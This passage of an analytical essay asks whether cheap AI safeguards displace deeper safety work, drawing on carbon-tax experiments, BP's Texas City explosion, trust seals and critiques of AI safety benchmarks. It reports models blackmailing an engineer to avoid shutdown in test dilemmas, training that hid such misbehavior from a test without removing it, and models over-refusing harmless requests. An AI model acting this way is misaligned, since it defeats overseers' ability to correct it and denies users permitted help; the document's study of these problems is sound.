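Other traffic research suggests that the kind of safeguard matters too. According to Vrolix, several researchers found that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes, such as better brakes, than for equipment that reduces harm in a crash, such as airbags. A driver can feel the brakes working every day but may never see an airbag open. If companies respond the same way, a dashboard that counts blocked attacks every day may encourage more risk-taking than an emergency plan they have never had to use.

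### Why a company is not a large driver

A single driver notices the brakes, judges the danger, chooses the speed and risks dying in a crash. In a company, one team may build the filter, another may decide when to release the model, and a third may set the budget for alignment research. The filter team might know exactly how many attacks the filter misses, while the people who approve releases know only that it exists. The company could then take more risk than anyone in it intended. It could also take less risk than an individual would if its rules require several people to agree.

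A filter also takes engineers, computing power and managers' time that the company could have spent on deeper safety work, whereas wearing a seat belt uses up nothing a driver needs to drive carefully. A filter can therefore displace deeper work even if nobody at the company feels any safer. It could also protect the rest of the safety budget, for example by showing executives how often people try to misuse the model. Studies of speed or distance can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure risk compensation and have almost nothing to do with budgets.

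Averages are also less useful for AI companies than for drivers. Even if a few drivers respond much more than the rest, the average still gives a good estimate of how a new law will affect millions of people. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and a single company that responds strongly could create most of the danger. The Israeli results suggest that such differences may be large, if safety systems really did encourage only the drivers who already broke rules.

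Drivers also learn from near misses and the crashes they see. A company may never have seen the kind of catastrophe its safeguards are meant to prevent, so it could overestimate them for years without finding out. Experiments on firms and policy choices are closer to a company's decision because they test whether people still support a demanding measure once they have an easier one.

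## Whether a cheap measure weakens commitment to a costly one

A government that wants to cut carbon emissions could tax them, which would raise the price of fuel and electricity. It could also require electricity companies to put customers on a renewable plan unless they ask for a different one. Economists call the second policy a nudge, because it steers people towards a choice without forbidding or taxing the alternatives. The tax would reduce emissions by much more, but the nudge costs people almost nothing. According to Raimi (2022), critics of nudges fear that they reduce public support for stronger climate policies.

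Raimi uses "crowding out" to mean that wanting to do one thing makes people less motivated to do another. Economists define displacement as a change in what people do. A company's managers could lose interest in alignment research and still fund it, or cut it while still thinking it as important as before.

### Support for a carbon tax

The behavioral scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the critics' fear in six experiments published in 2019. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they recall hearing people propose nudges as substitutes for other policies rather than as additions to them.

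In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers, and all of them read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a green-energy default, the nudge described above. Half of them could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The other half could choose the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, with or without the default.

The later experiments varied the policies, the participants and the order of the decisions. The table shows support for the more demanding policy, which was either the carbon tax or an expansion of Social Security, the US public pension.

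| Experiment | Demanding policy alone or first | Default also available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 2. Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 2. Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 3. Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 3. The same tax, with a default for retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 4. Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 4. Social Security, with a default for retirement savings | 59% | 41% |
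| 5. Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 5. Social Security, the same graduates | 64% | 54% |
| 6. Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Support for the demanding policy fell in all nine comparisons where the default addressed the same problem. Four of the nine falls were not statistically significant on their own. But if the default made no difference, the chance of support falling in all nine would be only about 1 in 500.

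The retirement default had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. The green-energy default weakened support for the tax, but in the fourth experiment, deciding on the tax first didn't reduce support for the default, which stayed at around 86%. If company boards behave similarly, it would be safer for them to settle the budget for deeper safety work before they consider a filter.

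Expertise did little to prevent this effect. In the fifth experiment, the default also reduced support for the demanding policies among graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. Only 641 of the 4,455 graduates the researchers contacted completed the survey, and they may not have been typical.

The default seems to weaken support for the tax partly because people overestimate what the default can do. Participants generally rated it at least as effective as the tax. In the sixth experiment, the researchers told some people that the default would do little because most emissions came from other sources. Support for the tax in this group was 72%, compared with 60% among people who had considered the default without this information. The correction didn't significantly reduce support for the default. An AI company could similarly tell its board how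 many attacks a filter misses without making the board want to remove the filter.

But the researchers also found that people who knew the tax was more effective were less likely to choose it when the default was available. The cost of the tax also seems to have mattered, since support rose to 73% when the researchers pointed out that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. A cheap option may give people an excuse to avoid an expensive one, even if they know the expensive one would do more.

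#### When a fall in support does harm

Suppose the tax would cut emissions by 100 million tons a year and the default would cut them by 10 million. The tax has a 50% chance of becoming law, so without the default the expected cut is 50 million tons. If the default lowers the chance to 45%, the expected cut rises to 55 million tons, 45 million from the tax and 10 million from the default. If it lowers the chance to 35%, the expected cut falls to 45 million.

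The default therefore does harm only if it lowers the chance of a tax by more than 10 percentage points, because it achieves a tenth as much as the tax. A more effective cheap measure can displace more and still help. If a filter would prevent 60% as much harm as some deeper safety work, adding it would do harm only if it made that work more than 60 percentage points less likely. (This assumes that the effects of the two measures simply add up.)

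A fall in support also does not always change whether a policy passes. In the first experiment, the tax would have won a referendum with or without the default. In the fourth, support fell from 61% to 43%, which would have turned a win into a defeat. All the choices were hypothetical, so nobody paid a tax or had to answer to voters.

#### Later work

The evidence from other researchers is mixed. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, proposes that policies aimed at individuals compete for limited attention with policies aimed at whole systems. If so, a manager who spends the week looking at a monitoring dashboard may stop thinking about what the model can access, even without believing that the dashboard is enough. *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) argues more broadly that researchers who study individual behavior should consider how their work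 affects larger reforms. But Hagmann and Loewenstein worked on the original experiments, so neither paper is an independent replication.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion, that focusing on personal sustainable behavior "rarely hinders and can boost climate policy support". One possible reason for the difference is that people who change their own habits may come to see themselves as caring about the climate, while participants who merely approve a default have made no such effort. Similarly, engineers who build a filter may become more committed to safety, while the executives who approve it may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

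### When companies offer the cheap measure

The researchers proposed the cheap measure in the carbon-tax experiments, but in practice it often comes from companies that would have to pay for the costly one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested whether companies can prevent strict environmental laws by voluntarily taking more modest steps. The participants were voters, environmental activists and government officials.

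Members of the public, activists and officials were all less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning that companies had adopted a modest voluntary program. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. These results are stronger evidence about AI policy than a survey of the public alone, because activists and officials do much of the work of getting a law passed.

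The response was not necessarily a mistake, because once companies have cut some of their pollution, a law has less left to achieve but may be just as expensive. Whether the public loses depends on how much the voluntary program reduces pollution and whether companies keep it up after the threat of a law has gone. Companies have an obvious reason to do just enough to remove that threat.

An AI safeguard could displace deeper work outside the company that adopts it. A developer might add a filter without cutting its alignment budget, but legislators who hear about the filter might drop a plan to give a regulator power over releases. The White House Accord could have this effect, since it is voluntary and covers much of the industry.

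### BP's Texas City refinery

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the managers of BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had to divide a real budget between cheap safety measures and expensive ones.

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled. The liquid overflowed through safety valves into a drum with an open chimney, shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary office trailers and injured 180.

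The refinery first installed a drum of this kind in the 1950s and replaced it with similar equipment in 1997. A safer design would have sent the overflow to a flare, which burns escaping gas in a controlled way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reports that BP engineers proposed connecting a flare in 2002, but the company chose a less expensive option. The board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe.

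#### Personal safety and process safety

Refineries have two largely separate safety problems. Personal safety is about preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, to prevent leaks, fires and explosions. Reminding workers to hold the handrail may prevent a fall, but dealing with a corroded pipe takes inspections, repairs and sometimes new equipment.

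Slips and falls happen often enough that a refinery's managers can tell within a year whether personal safety is improving. Explosions are so rare that a refinery can become much more dangerous over several years without having one. A manager who wants a number to show progress will therefore find personal safety much more convenient to measure than the risk of an explosion.

After the disaster, BP set up an independent panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP's falling injury rates reflected real improvements in personal safety, but that BP had wrongly taken them as a sign that process safety was acceptable at its five US refineries. This gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

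By other measures, process safety at Texas City was getting worse. Material escaped from the equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and in July of that year its managers told a visiting senior executive that their injury rate was the best ever.

#### The cost cuts

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had been underfunded since long before BP owned it. Between 1992 and 2000, the oil company Amoco and then BP cut the refinery's capital spending by 84%. Maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s, and spending on equipment for health, safety, the environment and safe operation fell by 78% between 1992 and 2002.

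BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999, and soon told its refineries to cut costs by 25%. One refinery manager thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Late in 2004, BP executives asked for another 25%. The head of the Texas City refinery objected and won back less than half of the cut, in a year when the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit.

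Bonuses at Texas City also gave more weight to cutting costs than to safety. Cost measures counted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the safety part depended only on the injury rate.

#### Whether the injury figures caused the neglect

The order of events suggests that the injury figures did not cause the neglect of process safety. If they had, spending on process safety should have fallen after managers began to rely on the figures. The cuts began in 1992, five years before the refinery started its program of watching workers and correcting unsafe behavior. Owners who wanted to save money had a reason to cut maintenance whatever the injury rate was.

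BP also had plenty of evidence that the injury rate was misleading. In 2002, a study that BP shared with executives in London praised personal safety at Texas City but warned of a possible major accident. It recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. In 2004, three BP engineers, including the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City, published an article about earlier accidents at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. They explained that traditional injury measures were a poor guide to process safety.

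A BP vice president responsible for safety told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that success with a less demanding measure can stop people from taking a more demanding one. But it is one person's explanation after a disaster, and citing good injury figures is less embarrassing than saying that repairs cost too much.

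After safety reviews and accident investigations, the refinery listed the process safety problems it needed to fix. It aimed to deal with 90% of them on time and managed 95% in 2002. In 2003 it stopped counting this work towards bonuses, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79%. The process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Budget pressure may also have contributed, but the timing fits the idea that managers put their effort into work that counted towards their bonuses.

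In a survey shortly before the explosion, workers described managers as "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. The consultants who ran the survey explained that injuries counted against a manager immediately, whereas neglected equipment might not fail until someone else was in charge.

Most likely, cost-cutting started the neglect and the injury figures helped it continue. It is impossible to say how much longer the neglect lasted because of those figures. Even with perfect information, BP might not have spent the $235 million. The Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs, and it had no mandate to establish what caused the explosion.

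#### Rules instead of equipment

Injury prevention is an imperfect comparison for an AI filter, because injury prevention was never supposed to prevent explosions, whereas a filter does reduce some of the danger that deeper work addresses. A closer parallel is a strategy the refinery's managers presented in July 2004 for complying with safety and environmental rules. Where possible, they would rely on people and procedures instead of buying new equipment. They acknowledged that this would save capital but leave less room for human error.

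Procedures and equipment both counted towards compliance. If the rules had not accepted procedures, BP would have had to buy more equipment or break the rules. Displacement is therefore more plausible here than in the case of the injury figures. A regulator that accepts either a filter or limits on a model's access would give an AI company the same choice, and the filter will usually be cheaper.

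*Risky Rewards* argues that BP's focus on personal safety was not a conscious choice, because many managers didn't understand how it differed from process safety or assumed that one would bring the other. That may be true of the focus on injury figures, but the managers who chose procedures over equipment had written down the risk. One refinery can evidently have both unwitting and knowing displacement. Better information would help with the unwitting kind but probably not the knowing kind.

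#### The regulator and the aftermath

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, also relied on injury figures, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this reduced OSHA's attention to rarer but much larger accidents. Texas City's good injury record therefore made both its owner and OSHA less likely to look for hazards that could cause such an accident.

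Refineries have since gained better warning of safety problems. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that a 2010 standard gave them common measures of process safety. The board had also asked OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions before making them, but as of March 2025 OSHA had still not done so.

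Texas City is only one refinery, and investigators studied it because it exploded. Other companies also judged process safety by injury rates, and most of their refineries didn't have a disaster on this scale. To show that relying on injury rates made an explosion more likely, researchers would have to compare these refineries with similar ones that didn't rely on them.

### Responsible Care and trust seals

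Voluntary programs allow that kind of comparison because some companies join and others don't. The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In the early years, the association had no explicit penalties for members who broke the codes.

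King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution of chemical companies that joined the industry's Responsible Care program with that of companies that didn't. Members tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and after the program began they improved more slowly than nonmembers. Membership may have protected companies from criticism and so reduced the pressure to improve. Another possible explanation is that companies with the most difficult pollution problems had the most to gain from joining and would have improved slowly anyway.

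The program may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that taking part reduced accidents, while their companion study found that it increased pollution. One possible reason is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. That would fit the economic models in which companies work hard on the risks they pay for and neglect the rest, but the two studies don't establish this explanation.

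Benjamin Edelman (2011) found a similar pattern in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. Websites could display a seal from the company TRUSTe to show that they treated visitors' personal information properly. Edelman checked sites with and without the seal against independent data on which websites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

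A website with a bad reputation has more reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe did little to check the sites it approved. Edelman calls this adverse selection, meaning that the offer attracts the wrong applicants. This can happen without the seal making any website worse. Seals from BBBOnline, a competing program with somewhat stricter requirements, were a slightly better sign that a site was trustworthy. AI certificates and red-team reports could have the same problem if they are easy to get.

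Adverse selection can look just like displacement. Airbags, for example, may have appeared to change how people drove because of who chose cars with airbags. Similarly, if AI companies with filters turned out to do less alignment research, the reason might be that they never meant to do much and added filters to look responsible. Removing the filters would then produce no extra research and leave users less protected.

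### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in who chose the cheap measure and in what it could have displaced.

| Case | Who chose the cheap measure | What it may have displaced | Evidence that it was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-tax experiments | Participants acting as policymakers | Support for a tax | Strong for stated support, but no real policy was at stake |
| Private-regulation experiments | Companies | Demand for a strict law | Strong for stated views, but not for whether laws pass |
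| BP's injury figures | BP managers and executives | Repairs and intervention by executives | Limited, because cost-cutting began earlier |
| BP's choice of procedures | Refinery managers | Safer equipment | Suggestive, because managers described the trade-off |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Cuts in pollution | Moderate, because companies chose whether to join |
| Trust seals | Website owners | Possibly visitors' own caution | Weak, because untrustworthy sites sought the seals |

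The strongest causal evidence comes from asking people what they would support. None of the participants controlled a safety budget, and many had probably given the policies little thought before. The people at BP knew far more about the choice and had much more at stake. But they were also trying to save money, which could explain both why they preferred cheap measures and why they neglected expensive ones.

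The size of the effect in real organizations is therefore unknown. A fall of 8 to 19 percentage points in support for a policy can't be converted into an offset share without knowing how much repair or research a company dropped because of the cheap measure. Even at Texas City, where investigators read more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, nobody could quantify that reduction.

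## Whether visible safety claims track safety

A company can most easily let a partial safeguard replace deeper work when outsiders can't tell the two apart. At Texas City, a good injury record satisfied both the regulator and the owner. AI companies' safety records consist largely of test scores, red-team reports and published policies. Critics think these often improve for reasons other than models becoming safer. If so, a company could neglect deeper work without looking worse than its rivals.

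### The charge of safety-washing

In the LessWrong post *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing. The post begins with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Its AI example is a company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". One commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl may not have been the first to use it.

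*Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, describes how a company could safety-wash by choosing whatever idea of safety suits it best, or by setting up a safety team, publicizing it and giving it little power. According to the post, this confuses people about what matters, leads some to support harmful companies by accident, and creates a false sense of security. It also weakens the incentive to do real safety work, and so could displace that work, because a company that already gets credit for being safe has less to gain by becoming safer.

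A safety measure can be useful and still be used for safety-washing. Scholl guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment a little, even if hotels put them up mainly to save money. A company could likewise exaggerate the importance of a filter that stops some attacks.

One reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected that people can measure a company's carbon emissions but don't agree on what makes AI safe. Some researchers count work on sexist chatbots as AI safety, while others consider it a distraction from preventing human extinction. The reader worried that the term would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who preferred a different approach. The objection is a good reason not to infer safety-washing from a company's choice of topic, but it is weaker against accusations that researchers can check by measurement.

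### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues set aside the question of motive and asked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score, and these scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

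For each safety test, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on the test with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

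| What the test is supposed to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
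| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Two preference tests, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, are common measures of alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, an AI model grades the answers. Since people usually prefer competent answers, a developer can score higher on both tests by building a more capable model.

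Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. Just as importantly, they found that more capable models were often worse at resisting flattery and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

A test can also combine safety and capability without making this obvious. One example is the Brier score, which developers use to check whether a model knows how likely it is to be right. Lower scores are better. For a model that has the same confidence in every answer:

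Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first term of the Brier score measures misplaced confidence, and the second is small if the model is nearly always right. Suppose one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model that is 90% confident and right 80% of the time is overconfident, but its score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

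None of this proves deceit. Ren and colleagues say that developers can present capability gains as safety advances "intentionally or not". For example, Google DeepMind reported part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Ren and colleagues criticize this but call it a mistake. A more capable model may also be safer in some respects. If it gives wrong medical advice to fewer patients, those patients benefit even if its developer was only trying to make it smarter.

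A high correlation with capability makes a safety score poor evidence of safety work. Suppose two developers each raise their TruthfulQA score by 10 points. One spent a year on honesty research, while the other trained a larger model and closed its honesty team. Nobody could tell from the scores which developer had done the research. But a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability.

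### Later checks on the tests

Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models to see whether tests meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability tests usually did, but safety tests often didn't. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, although for privacy and unsafe behavior the relationship with capability was negative. The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

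A model can fail a safety test because it reasons poorly. In one question from the bias test BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A sexist model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

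Tests of refusal were more reliable, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company that reported only the refusal rate for harmful requests could raise it by making its model refuse almost everything. Reporting the rate for harmless requests as well would expose this.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an even simpler way to do well on a test called R-Judge. A model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and says whether each was unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is:

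F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models did worse than this, although all five could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. A monitor that flagged everything would be useless to the staff who had to check its alarms.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on R-Judge and two other tests for AI agents. Each of the three models below came first on one of the measures. The measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest.

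| Model | Recognizes harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoids completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The tests measure different behavior, so their results can differ. But a company that can choose which result to publish has a good chance of finding a flattering one. AgentHarm gives a better safety score to a model that completes less of a harmful task, and Llama-3.1-8B was among the least capable of the 18 models, so it may have scored well partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

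Claims about how safety scores relate to one another also need data from many models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

A safety test that measures something real may still leave out most of what matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 34% stated which risks they covered.

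Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each kind of harmful request that a model fails to refuse by how common that kind is in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a rate about seven times as high. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common. By this formula, the model would fail on self-harm about once in 90,000 conversations and on sexual content about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A full estimate of risk would also include how much harm each failure does.

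Whether safety seems to come with capability can depend on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity. Safety on this test had a correlation of only about 0.10 with models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which Ren and colleagues had counted as a measure of alignment.

*Safety Washing*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term for evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe language models are. It describes five ways this can happen, using evidence from other researchers' published results, and combines them into a Safety Washing Index, a list of criteria for auditors. The index could help a regulator spot a weak claim, but companies that knew the criteria might work to satisfy them instead of making their models safer.

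### Training for the test

Anthropic's own research provides one of the clearest examples of a test score improving much more than the behavior it was meant to measure. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behavior out of its Claude models.

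The first training examples were dilemmas much like those in the test. About 10,000 examples of good behavior reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior rate on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

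The researchers then tried examples in which the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These examples worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Because the advice explained why some actions were better than others but also looked very different from the test, it is hard to say how much of the wider improvement came from teaching reasons and how much from avoiding the test's own scenarios.

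Two released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

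Someone who saw only the test scores would think both kinds of training had solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases like the test risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. This partial safeguard also removes a warning, since the blackmail results before the training gave Anthropic a reason to look for a deeper fix. A company that stopped once the score reached 1% would no longer have had that reason, even though most of the problem remained.

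The audits also have limits. Anthropic acknowledges in related research that automated evaluations such as its tool Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. If audit scores became the figures everybody watched, developers would be tempted to train for those as well, so at least some tests would have to be kept from them.

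### Red-team reports as evidence

Red-teaming avoids some of these problems because the testers can invent new attacks. But Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether it was becoming "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They surveyed recent cases and research and found that the purpose of red-teaming was often vague, and that projects varied in what the team tested, who took part, what resources they had and what decisions followed. Yet they noted that red-teaming was central to policy discussions and companies' public statements.

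Two companies could make the same announcement, that 20 experts have tested a new model, after very different tests. At one company, the experts might spend a week attacking the finished chatbot and hand over a list of tricks to block. This shows how well the model's filters cope with a week of attacks. At the other, they might spend three months testing the model with its filters switched off, which shows how dangerous it is without them, and the company won't release it until they are satisfied.

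A list of problems found and fixed also doesn't show how many remain. Two teams working separately could roughly estimate this with the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses, so it has probably found about a quarter of all weaknesses, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to spot.

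In 2025, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, still regarded red-teaming as an important way to assess whether AI systems pose safety or security risks. This is compatible with Feffer and colleagues' criticism, because a red team can show that a model is dangerous much more convincingly than it can show that it is safe.

### The risk that remains

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if they find any. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but speak only for themselves. They complain that no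 company stated in its framework how much risk it would accept with its safeguards in place, or how it would estimate that risk.

Developing AI has been compared to crossing a minefield. Companies' safety frameworks explain how to avoid the mines a company can detect, but offer little protection against those it can't. A company may leave a dangerous capability off its list, its tests may miss one that is on the list, or its safeguards may fail. If these failures are independent and each has a 10% chance of happening, a dangerous capability has about a 27% chance of getting through.

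Collman and colleagues want companies to publish such estimates, as NASA often does for catastrophic failures. They also admire the oil industry's practice of recording every known risk with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it. But recording a risk doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it, as when BP failed to heed warnings about its Texas City refinery.

Collman and colleagues argue that a company should publish its risk estimate largely so that outsiders can challenge it, which they can't do if the company keeps it private. This is their answer to the objection that any estimate would be a guess and critics would attack it. A precise figure could still do harm if it reassured people more than the evidence justified. A board told that the risk is 0.1% may worry less than one told that nobody knows the risk.

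Published estimates would also make risk compensation easier to see. Suppose a company puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from its model at 1%, and a new filter cuts this to 0.4%. A year later it releases a more capable model with the same filter and puts the risk at 1% again. Outsiders could see that the new model's added risk had cancelled the filter's benefit. If the company had only described its safeguards as adequate in both years, outsiders would have seen no change.

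### What outside evaluators would need to see

Developers can fairly reply that they publish some of the most damaging evidence themselves. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering what *Teaching Claude Why* reports, because they couldn't have trained the models. But a company chooses which of its findings to publish, so outsiders need some way to learn what it leaves out.

One way to verify a company's safety claims would be to let outside evaluators work inside it, where they could see unpublished results and check its risk estimates. Collman and colleagues would prefer companies to publish those estimates, but suggest they at least share them with auditors and regulators in closed sessions. The auditors and regulators would need the skill to recognize an inadequate plan and the power to halt dangerous research.

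A company can reasonably ask to limit what evaluators publish, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help people attack a model. Such limits can still make a report much less useful. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw two weeks before a release and waits three months to publish, customers will use the model for more than two months before they find out. Readers also can't judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

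To detect displacement, evaluators would need to see more than the model. An evaluator could test a model for deception very well and still not learn that the company has halved its alignment team. Somebody would have to compare the company's budgets, staffing and release plans from before and after it added a safeguard.

Volunteering for this kind of scrutiny would also be some evidence of a company's good faith, because a company with a lot to hide has good reason to avoid evaluators who can publish bad news without its approval. Untrustworthy websites, by contrast, sought trust seals because the seals were easy to get.

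## What AI developers did after adding safeguards

When Trammell published his model in 2024, he thought safety concerns were hardly restraining AI developers, so there was little restraint for a new safeguard to weaken. By 2026 some developers were clearly holding back. Anthropic kept a model from the public, and OpenAI interrupted its training and shelved a model it had planned to release. The two companies' next actions are some of the first direct evidence on whether safeguards lead AI developers to take more risk.

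Companies announce what they release and often explain why, so outsiders can sometimes judge whether a safeguard led a company to release a riskier system sooner. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether deeper safety work shrank, because companies disclose little about their safety budgets and staff.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations, which would use it to secure important software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

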